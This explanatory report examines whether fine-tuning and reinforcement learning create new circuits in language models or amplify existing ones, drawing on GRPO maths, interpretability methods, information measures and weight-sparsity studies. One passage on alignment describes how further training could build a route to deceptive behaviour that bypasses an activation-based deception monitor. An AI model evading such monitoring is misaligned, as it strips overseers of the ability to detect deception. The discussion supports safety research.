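# Whether fine-tuning and reinforcement learning build new mechanisms in language models or amplify existing ones

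## What post-training is, and what "new" could mean inside a network

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network to predict each next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, which produces a base model. Post-training is everything after that, mainly supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. Post-training produced the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, which write out long reasoning before they answer and solve much harder problems than their base models. Researchers disagree about what post-training does to the network. It may make the network use mechanisms from pretraining more often and more reliably,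 combine those mechanisms in new ways, or build new ones.

### From predicting text to a reasoning model

A base model continues text. Given a mathematics problem, it may continue with a solution or with another problem, since both are plausible on a web page. It has nonetheless learned a good deal of mathematics. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that this text was rich in mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. A base model may therefore have already been trained on other models' reasoning, so a behaviour credited to "pretraining alone" may come partly from those models.

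Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same objective as pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, so that each token of the answer becomes more probable given the tokens before it. When a stronger model wrote the answers, the procedure is called distillation. DeepSeek distilled R1's reasoning into six smaller models by fine-tuning each for two or three passes over about 800,000 examples, according to the supplement to the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

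In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model has no example answers to copy. It writes its own, and a program checks them, for instance by comparing the final number with the known one or by running code against tests. The older reinforcement learning from human feedback takes its reward from human preferences, usually through a second model that predicts them. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a reward for the outcome arrives only at the last token. It doesn't identify which step of a long solution made the answer right or wrong.

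GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is the RLVR algorithm behind R1. For each problem it samples a group of answers and scores each one against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which determines how strongly the update changes that answer's probability. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per problem. Suppose 3 are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other 13 earn 0. The mean is 0.19 and the standard deviation 0.39, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.08 and each wrong one about −0.48. The update makes every token in the correct answers more probable, including tokens that didn't help reach the solution, and makes the tokens in the wrong answers less probable. Because the advantages sum to zero, each of the 3 correct answers has more than four times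 the weight of a wrong one. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep training stable.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. *NGRPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of the algorithm, notes that some training recipes discard such groups. A group of 16 will include at least one correct answer about 15% of the time if the model solves the problem once in 100 attempts, but less than 2% of the time if it solves it once in 1,000. This is the main reason to suspect that RLVR can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. However, every update also changes the model that draws the next samples, so success on easy problems can make harder ones solvable.

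DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to its base model, with no supervised stage, and called the result R1-Zero. Over 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, the model wrote more than five million answers. Its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 was trained in four stages: fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, reinforcement learning, a second and larger round of fine-tuning, and more reinforcement learning with added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Most reasoning models are trained with a similar mix of methods, which makes it hard to attribute an internal change to any one of them.

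### Circuits, features and the tools for finding them

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their output to a list of numbers kept for each position. These numbers and the intermediate outputs of the components are the model's activations. A mechanism is an identifiable part of this computation that performs some function, and a circuit is the set of connected components that carries it out.

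Researchers find circuits by interfering with the network and watching how its output changes. The cruder method, ablation, replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many texts, to see which behaviours fail. Activation patching is more precise. The researcher saves a component's activations from one prompt, then swaps them in while the model runs on a slightly different prompt. If the answer moves towards the one the first prompt produced, that component matters for the difference between the two answers.

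In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) used a fast approximation of patching to study how four small models spot mistakes in sums, using texts such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Fewer than 0.1% of the network's connections were enough to reproduce the behaviour. The central components were what they call consistency heads, attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond to whether the digits of the two written results match but do not redo the sum. When the same wrong number appeared in both places ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"), one of the models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, classified only 12% of the test pairs correctly, even though all four models could complete the sum without error. The correct total can be read from the network's activations only in the later layers, after the check has run.

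A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for a recognisable concept or behaviour. One way to find many at once is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained to rebuild each set of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers then label an entry by reading the texts on which it is active. If the behaviour of interest is known in advance, a subtraction will do. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, averaged a model's activations just before it wrote "wait" and began to reconsider, and subtracted the average at similar tokens where no reconsidering followed. The difference $v$ is a steering vector. Steering usually means adding such a vector to the activations as the model runs. Zhu and colleagues instead scaled up whatever amount of it was already present:

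$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha\, v \langle h, v \rangle$$

A positive $\alpha$ produced longer answers with more reconsidering, and raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a set of 500 mathematics problems by 12 percentage points. A negative $\alpha$ does the opposite. (If $v$ has length 1, setting $\alpha$ to −1 deletes the direction altogether, which is how one ablates a feature.)

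### Amplification, recombination and new mechanisms

If a base model contains the digit-matching check and occasionally runs it after finishing a sum, post-training could make the model much better at catching its own mistakes in at least three different ways.

Training might amplify the existing check, so that the model runs it after most sums instead of a few. The same heads would compare the same digits, and only the frequency, strength or reliability of the check would change. Training must still change some weights, but a small change to whatever triggers the check could be enough.

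Or the trained model might run the check at a new point, such as halfway through a long derivation, just before it reuses an intermediate result. It might also connect the check to something that never fed it before. This is recombination, in which existing mechanisms respond to new situations or join into a procedure that the base model did not use. Bertolazzi and colleagues built an example by hand by adding a link between two existing parts of Qwen-2.5-1.5B. They copied activations from layer 22, where the correct sum is available, back into layer 1, and detection of the doubled error rose by about 81 percentage points. A reasoning model could get much the same effect without rewiring by writing the sum out again. The late-layer result then becomes a token that enters the network at the first layer, so the consistency heads can compare it with the earlier 16. That last step is a conjecture,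 but it suggests how longer written reasoning could improve ability a great deal without changing the circuits.

Finally, the trained model might check a sum by a method the base model has no machinery for, such as casting out nines, which takes each number's remainder on division by nine and tests whether the remainders still add up. For 5 + 8 = 16, the left side leaves 4 and the right side leaves 7, so the sum is wrong. If the trained network computes these remainders and nothing in the base model did, training has produced a new mechanism, meaning a computation with no counterpart in the base model.

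### Why the line is hard to draw

Casting out nines consists of adding digits and comparing the results, and a base model can very likely do both. If a model learns this check during post-training, the method is new, but it recombines operations the model already had. At the level of single multiplications, nothing in any network is ever new. A claim that training created a mechanism therefore means little until its author specifies how large a piece counts as one mechanism. The claim also requires a search of the base model, because an existing circuit can be mistaken for a new one if nobody looked for it before.

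Absence is as hard to define as novelty. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to almost every string of tokens, so strictly speaking, hardly any answer is outside a base model's range. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose asking instead what a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. Some behaviours appear under ordinary sampling. Others are in the tail of the distribution and appear only over many attempts, and some lie behind a barrier, a series of improbable intermediate steps that the model must get through before any success appears. I think this is the right solution, or at least that no better one is available, but it makes the presence of a capability depend on how much sampling and search someone is willing to do.

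A model can fail every problem on a test and still have some of the ability being tested. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two operations on strings of digits but never showed them the two combined. On 150 test problems that required the combination, none of the models succeeded in 64 attempts at each problem. Reinforcement learning then left two of them at zero and raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, to 48% with a single attempt per problem. The training logs show that Gemma improved because it already had a few correct solutions to reinforce. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. Testing an operation on its own can also mislead. Some of Qu's other models had seen one of the operations only inside longer problems. They failed nearly every test of that operation alone, yet used it correctly within some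 complete solutions.

Reconsidering a step is the best-known example of a behaviour that looked new. The *Nature* supplement tracks it through R1-Zero's training. The word "wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000, while a wider list of reflective words rose five- to sevenfold. These are counts, and the answers grew longer throughout training. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, close to the spike, so part of the rise may reflect more room to write.

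Zhu and colleagues looked for the same habit in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model without reasoning training, and found that it reconsidered its work in 0.6% of cases. When they gave it the opening of a reasoning model's solution, cut off just before that model had reconsidered, the rate rose to 18.6%, compared with almost 100% for the reasoning model. The behaviour was therefore present but rare in the base model. However, a model trained to continue text may write "wait" because similar passages are often followed by "wait", without checking for errors. The comparison is also imperfect because the reasoning model was a distilled one, and DeepSeek lists its starting point as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a relative of the model that Zhu and colleagues tested, with extra mathematical training.

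Qu, and Li and Liu, define their categories by what a model can produce, whereas this report uses amplification, recombination and new mechanism to describe what happens inside it. Their evidence therefore does not fully answer the question here. For example, a base model might solve a problem once in 50 attempts by a lucky guess, and training might then build a proper method that succeeds every time. Measured by successes alone, this would count as amplification, although inspecting the circuits would show that training had built a different method.

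### Elicitation and acquisition

On the elicitation view, post-training draws out what a model learned in pretraining. Li and Liu use "elicitation" for training that only makes already reachable behaviour more reliable. Qu traces the view to work by Yue and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues. Yue and colleagues found that base models often catch up with their trained versions when given enough attempts, though researchers dispute what this result means. Zhao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's output on patterns from its pretraining data. Zhu and colleagues hold the same view about reflection. The persona selection model extends it from skills to character, with post-training selecting among personas that the base model could already imitate.

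The acquisition view holds that post-training can also teach a model what pretraining did not. Its defenders point out that checking an answer is often easier than writing a perfect one, so a model that searches for answers and has them reliably checked may find strategies nobody demonstrated. They also cite experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which models that had learned two functions separately then used reinforcement learning to learn a combination withheld from earlier training. This report calls that recombination, and much of the dispute is over whether it counts as a new capability. *DeepSeek-R1* contains statements that fit both views. Its introduction expresses the hope that unrestricted reinforcement learning will bring out "novel reasoning capabilities", and its conclusion credits pretrained models with "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks".

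Li and Liu add that we can't tell which view is right from the name of the algorithm. Distillation can give a small model behaviour that it would never have sampled by itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only shift probabilities. I expect both views to be right about some skills and some training runs, so it is more useful to ask about a particular mechanism than about post-training in general.

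The answer matters to alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, because it affects how long findings about a model's internals remain valid. Suppose a team finds a direction in the activations that marks statements the model can be shown to recognise as false, and builds an alarm that monitors it. The developer then runs another round of reinforcement learning, and the model becomes far more capable. If the training only amplified existing mechanisms, the alarm probably still works, perhaps with a new threshold. If it recombined them, the team's description of each part may still be correct while its account of when the parts operate, and on what, is out of date. If it built a new route to the same behaviour that bypasses the monitored direction, the alarm could fail to detect deception. The team would then have to repeat much of its work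 after every substantial round of training, or find a way to tell which findings no longer held.

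## What theory predicts about training a model on its own outputs

During reinforcement learning, a model learns only from its own answers, which favours what the base model already does. Fairly simple mathematics shows how strong this effect should be and when it should fail.

### The best policy under a penalty for drifting

Many RLVR recipes penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: take the trained model's answers and average the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become. If nothing has changed, the result is zero. Write $q(y|x)$ for the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to problem $x$, and $\pi(y|x)$ for the trained model's probability. Training then tries to maximise

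$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, treat the common RLVR algorithms as variants of this objective, although they write the coefficient as $1/\beta$.

The best possible policy (a model considered as a rule for choosing answers) has a simple form:

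$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{q(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. No policy does better than $\pi^*$, because the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is never above zero and reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Now let a correct answer earn 1 and a wrong one 0. If the base model solves a problem with probability $p$, the optimal policy solves it with probability

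$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, the multiplier $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 148. A 1% success rate becomes about 60%, while a rate of one in a million becomes only about 0.015%. The results differ this much because, at this $\beta$, a reward of 1 offsets the penalty for a divergence of at most 5. Making a 1% answer certain requires a divergence of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, and making a one-in-a-million answer certain requires 13.8.

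The formula also multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. If the base model reaches nine tenths of its correct answers by one method and a tenth by another, the optimal policy keeps that nine-to-one ratio. In terms of outputs, it amplifies both methods equally, even if the base model hardly ever used one of them. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model conditioned on answering correctly, which is why some researchers describe fine-tuning as conditioning.

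Developers can shrink or remove the penalty, though, so it can't be the main obstacle to learning something rare. With $\beta = 0.05$, the multiplier is about 485 million, and the probability of the one-in-a-million answer rises to 99.8%. But the model has to find that answer first, and only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 samples would contain it. If every problem in R1-Zero's training had been and stayed that hard, the model would have produced about five correct answers among more than five million. Each would have had a large effect, since GRPO gives a lone success in a group of 16 an advantage of about +3.9, against −0.26 for each failure. But almost every other group would have taught the model nothing.

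### Whether the base model sets a limit

A stricter version of this argument concerns a model's support, the set of answers to which it gives nonzero probability. If the base model gives an answer zero probability, the formula leaves it at zero, and the model never samples the answer, so it never receives a reward for it. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs therefore can't take the model outside the base model's support.

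This is correct, but it rules out almost nothing, because hardly any answer has a probability of exactly zero. Wu and colleagues point out that the softmax function makes each possible next token's probability proportional to the exponential of its score, and an exponential is never zero. Exact zeros do arise if developers choose to sample only from the most probable tokens at each step.

Like Li and Liu, Wu and colleagues use a practical boundary instead. They count a problem as accessible if the model's chance $s$ of solving it exceeds a threshold, and they estimate this by checking whether any of $n$ sampled answers is correct. The chance of at least one success is $1-(1-s)^n$, so problems with $s$ far below $1/n$ will nearly always look inaccessible. Training can raise a solution's probability from negligible to observable without changing the strict support.

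In each of their model comparisons, the trained model lost more problems than it gained, though researchers dispute how to interpret such tests. The formula for the optimum doesn't predict these losses, because its multiplier is always greater than 1, so the chance of success can only rise on any problem it covers. The losses must come from ways real training departs from the optimum. With a limited number of samples, a correct but uncommon method may not appear for a long time, while each update moves probability towards the methods that did. The model also uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that helps with one can hurt another, including test problems it never trained on.

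If sampling is the bottleneck, outside demonstrations should help, because they can contain answers the model would almost never write. Wu and colleagues found some evidence for this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with DAPO, a method similar to GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks. DAPO reduced that number on four, even though it did better on several tasks when the model had only a few attempts.

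The formula also overstates the limit because it treats each problem separately. Suppose a problem takes three steps and the base model gets each one right 1% of the time, so it solves the whole problem once in a million attempts. Suppose also that the training set includes easier problems that each need only one of the steps. Training can raise the success rate on those from 1% to 60%, as in the example above. If the improvement carries over to the three-step problem, the model's success rate there rises to $0.6^3$, or about 22%, before it has ever been rewarded for solving it.

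Another way around the limit is to move the starting point. ProRL, the main model that Wu and colleagues tested, was trained with periodic resets of the reference copy used in the penalty. If each reset makes the current model the new reference, the multiplier applies again. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.2$ would multiply the odds of success by about 3.3 million and raise the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to 77%, provided that sampling had found the answer. The second version of ProRL gained only 48 problems and lost 175, so resetting the reference does not by itself solve the search problem.

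Training in stages works only if the model can already sometimes succeed at the next stage, as Qu found with small models. When it does work, the model is probably recombining existing abilities, since the base model could already perform each step occasionally. However, no theorem rules out small changes adding up over thousands of updates to a computation that the base model did not have.

### Why training stays close without a penalty

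Without the penalty, all policies that always answer correctly are equally good, so the formula no longer picks one out. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning still tends to find a solution close to the original model. It samples answers from the model itself and makes the successful ones more likely, so it mostly moves probability between answers the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards the example answers, however far they are from the model's own.

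Their clearest demonstration uses a small image classifier. The researchers trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even answer for an even digit and any odd answer for an odd one. If the network usually answers "4" when shown a 4, reinforcement learning rewards that answer, so there is little need to change it. A supervised dataset might instead label every even digit "0", and the network would then have to move nearly all its probability to "0" to get the same score. Networks trained with either method learned the task, but the supervised network forgot more about clothing.

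When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted the amount forgotten against the KL divergence on the digit task, the results from both methods fell on a single curve. (They averaged the divergence over the original model's answers, whereas the penalty above averages over the trained model's.) A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation. They then worked out which labels would achieve perfect accuracy with the smallest divergence, and trained a supervised network on those. It forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network that had been through reinforcement learning also matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting. This suggests that the answers a model trains on matter more than the algorithm, which fits Li and Liu's point that a method's name doesn't determine what it does.

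The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on real models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. Across dozens of settings, it improved the models at the new task with almost no loss on unrelated benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning improved them at the new task but made older skills considerably worse. KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in the language models, explaining 71% of the variation.

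Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning by pushing probability away from wrong answers. To separate this effect from that of training on the model's own samples, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives that varied both features. The objectives that used the model's own samples changed the model less, including one that ignored wrong answers. This is good evidence that self-generated data causes the smaller change.

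It is weaker evidence about mechanisms. A model can keep all its old skills and still gain a new circuit. KL divergence also measures how far the outputs move, which doesn't reliably indicate which weights change. Shenfeld and colleagues found that neither the size nor the sparsity of the weight changes tracked forgetting consistently. And even the nearest solution is far from the base model when a task demands something that model almost never does.

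### Counting the information that training must supply

Another way to tell whether training elicits an ability or teaches it is to measure how much the model must learn from the training data. If the model already has the ability, a few examples should be enough to indicate which ability the developer wants; otherwise, the model has to learn the ability itself from the data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of this amount in bits.

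They start from the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the correct answer probability $1/8$, a code based on its predictions needs $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits to transmit that answer. If it is certain of the answer, the code needs none. Now train the model on $n$ examples, and record the cost of each answer just before the model learns from it. Once training ends, measure the average cost of answers to new examples. The excess description length (EDL) is

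$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the number of bits needed to encode answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ under the weights $\theta_{i-1}$ from before that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average number of bits per answer on new examples under the final weights. The sum is the total for the training answers while the model was still learning, and the subtracted term is the total for the same number of new answers after training. The difference is the information the model absorbed that helps it with cases it hasn't seen. If the answers are coin flips, each training answer takes one bit when the model first sees it and each new answer still takes one bit after training, so EDL is zero even if the model memorises all the training answers.

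Two of the toy models in the paper show how eliciting differs from teaching. For eliciting, suppose the base model can do eight tasks, each of which would give a different answer to the first question, and it assigns equal probability to each being the one the developer wants. Encoding the first answer takes 3 bits. That answer identifies the task, so the remaining answers take no more bits, and total EDL stays at 3 bits however many examples follow.

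For teaching, suppose the model has to learn $K$ unrelated facts, each worth $\Delta$ bits, from examples that each show one fact at random. Donoway and colleagues derive

$$\mathrm{EDL} \approx K\Delta\left[1 - \left(1 + \frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right]$$

With 1,000 facts worth 3 bits each, the two cases look like this:

| Training examples | Eliciting one of 8 known tasks (bits per example) | Teaching 1,000 facts (bits per example) |
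|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.79 |
| 1,790 | 0.0017 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.30 |

EDL per example falls from the start when training elicits an ability. When training teaches an ability, EDL per example rises until the model has seen most of the facts, then falls as the examples begin to repeat. Total EDL is 3 bits in the first case and nearly 3,000 in the second. These patterns are less clear in real data, partly because models quickly learn the format of an answer, which can produce an early burst of learning that has little to do with the ability itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

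In a preview of experiments on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a model trained on simple stories, they report the predicted patterns. In the most convincing test, they first taught a model to multiply in one notation. This changed a later multiplication task from a teaching case to an eliciting one and cut the information it required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* applies the same measure to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. It found that a few bits from a single example can often elicit a large part of a model's best performance.

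In earlier experiments, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limited how many parameters training could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, a tiny fraction of a model with billions.

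Donoway and colleagues define EDL only for supervised fine-tuning, but training fewer parameters also limits how much information reinforcement learning can add. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after GRPO trained only 13 parameters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The update takes up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Supervised fine-tuning with fewer than 100 trainable parameters barely improved on the starting model, even on its own training problems. The method builds each change from the main directions of an existing weight matrix, mixed through fixed random matrices, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it can shrink the update to a single trainable parameter. A complete method for solving arithmetic word problems wouldn't fit in 208 bits, so the network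 must have supplied nearly all of it. This is strong evidence of reuse on GSM8K, but the problems are easy and the model had already been through post-training, so a long training run on much harder problems may work differently.

Rewards also provide little information for reinforcement learning. A right-or-wrong reward carries the most information, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. The average falls to 0.08 bits per answer at a 1% success rate, and to about 0.00002 bits at one in a million. Even at one bit each, right-or-wrong rewards for the more than five million answers in R1-Zero's training would have provided only about two thirds of a megabyte.

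But a small amount of information doesn't guarantee that the mechanism is old. Programs that learn chess by playing against themselves start from little more than the rules, and the rest comes from computation. The measure also can't separate amplification from recombination. If a model knows 100 operations and a task needs two particular ones in a particular order, specifying that pair takes only $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13$ bits, so a procedure the model had never used would look like an elicited one. Donoway and colleagues state explicitly that EDL measures how much predictions improve, not how the model produces them.

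### Chess, where the base model has less to reuse

If these arguments are right, reinforcement learning should depend most on earlier supervised training in areas where the base model is weak. Chess is a useful test because a program can check every move. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 12,002 positions, each with a strong move and a written explanation. The model's answers were perfectly formatted, but only 38% of its moves were legal, and on 100 new positions it falsely announced checkmate 28 times. This is an extreme case of a model learning the format before it can reliably follow the rules. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning then raised legal moves to 52% and eliminated the false checkmates. The theory predicts this kind of improvement, because a model that makes a legal move 38% of the time already produces many successes for reinforcement learning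 to reward.

The choice of supervised data also affects how the model later reasons. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* found that fine-tuning a model to predict the best move directly prepared it well for reinforcement learning, which then substantially improved the quality of its moves. However, its written reasoning often became inconsistent with the move it chose. Models trained on sequences of several moves played about as well after reinforcement learning, and their reasoning matched their moves. Neither the models' scores nor a count of bits would reveal this difference.

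## Which weights change

The simplest way to look inside a trained network is to compare its weights with the ones it started from. Many developers publish both versions, so anyone can subtract one from the other. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, did this for ten models that developers had trained with seven different algorithms. They measured update sparsity, the share of weights that are the same before and after training:

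$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\|\theta^1 - \theta^0\|_0}{n}$$

$\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the weights before and after training, $n$ is the number of weights, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that differ. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001.

Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. For R1-Zero, the figure was 86.0%, even after thousands of training steps. This is weaker evidence for amplification than it seems, because the weights that did change could still be numerous enough to hold new mechanisms. R1-Zero has 671 billion weights, so the 14% that changed come to about 94 billion, which is more than most open language models contain in total.

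### What the first measurements found

Mukherjee and colleagues use the term "reinforcement learning" broadly. Six of their ten models come from methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. The other four come from on-policy methods such as GRPO, which train on the model's own fresh samples. Both kinds gave sparse updates, so sparsity can't be specific to models trained on their own attempts.

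The share of weights that changed depended more on how closely the training answers resembled what the model would have written anyway than on the training algorithm. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left less than 8% unchanged. A KL penalty made almost no difference (69.8% unchanged with it, 68.8% without). Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the training answers matter more than the algorithm.

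The changes were spread fairly evenly over all the layers, and only the small normalisation layers stayed almost the same. The updates also had nearly full rank, averaging more than 99% of the maximum. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions needed to describe it. It counts every direction that isn't exactly zero, however weak, so an update with nearly full rank can still be small. A matrix of tiny random numbers would usually have full rank too.

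Next, the researchers repeated two training runs with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. With a tolerance of 0.00001, the new models matched the originals in 94.0% of their weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, an on-policy method. With a tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights matched. This complete match is weak evidence, because at the learning rate in these runs a weight typically moves about 0.0000005 per step and would need some 200 steps in one direction to exceed the tolerance. The new models also did slightly better on tests. The PRIME version scored 72.2% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the original.

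Different runs also tended to change the same weights. When two runs differed only in their random seed, each changed about 37% of the weights, which is also the overlap expected by chance. In fact, about 60% of the weights that one run changed had also changed in the other. The overlap stayed well above chance when the researchers changed the seed, the data and the algorithm together. They concluded that the pretrained model contains a partly reusable subnetwork that reinforcement learning adjusts, while the other weights contribute little.

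### How rounding hides small changes

Other researchers soon questioned whether training had really left the remaining weights alone. Most open models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, and anything in between is rounded.

Training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format. It adds each update to that copy, then rounds the result to bfloat16 for the next pass through the network. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides a running average of the gradient (the direction and strength of the change that would improve the objective) by the gradient's typical size. Each update is therefore close to the learning rate, which is tiny, regardless of the gradient's size.

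Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, estimate as a rule of thumb that a weight $w$ has to move by about $|w|/256$ before its bfloat16 value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. At a learning rate of 0.000003, moving that far takes about 26 steps in the same direction. With steps in random directions, it would take closer to 700, because the typical distance moved grows only with the square root of the number of steps. A run of a few hundred steps can therefore apply updates to every weight without changing most of the stored values.

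Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. At their learning rate, a typical step immediately changes the bfloat16 values only of weights smaller than about 0.0008, and 95% to 98% of the weights in these models are larger than that. Raising the learning rate much further made training unstable, so ordinary reinforcement learning almost always uses learning rates too low for a single step to change most bfloat16 values.

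Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured both copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model during training. With GRPO, the average step changed the following share of the weights:

| Number format | Weights changed per step |
|---|---|
| FP32 (the precise copy) | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

Every row shows the same update with different rounding. Four other kinds of reinforcement learning gave nearly the same FP32 and bfloat16 figures. In models of up to 671 billion parameters, at least 98% of bfloat16 values also stayed the same at each step.

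These figures are for single steps, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared the start and end of whole runs, over which small changes accumulate. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the Zhu and colleagues who studied "wait") also point out that, under Mukherjee and colleagues' tolerance, a weight can double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged. When they compared the stored values exactly, reinforcement learning had left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and supervised fine-tuning 0.6% to 19%. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning, 36% and 38%, came from the two versions of ProRL, which had trained for unusually long.

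The result can depend heavily on the test. For DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model, the exact comparison finds 53.8% of weights unchanged. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, kept the older tolerance and got 77.4% for the same pair of models. They also list a supervised model with 60% of its weights unchanged and a reinforcement learning model with 47%, so the ranges for the two training methods overlap.

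Zhu and colleagues then raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues had already found that it disappeared when they trained entirely in FP32, though performance didn't improve. Reinforcement learning usually changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, partly because developers run it at lower learning rates. But it still changes nearly every weight in the higher-precision copy, mostly by too little to show after rounding.

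### Whether the visible changes follow a pattern

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the updates look sparse, but they think it also reveals a real preference in where training makes its larger changes. Their explanation starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece responds to one input direction, $v_i$, and produces output in one direction, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The directions of the strongest pieces are the principal directions, where a small change tends to affect the model's behaviour most.

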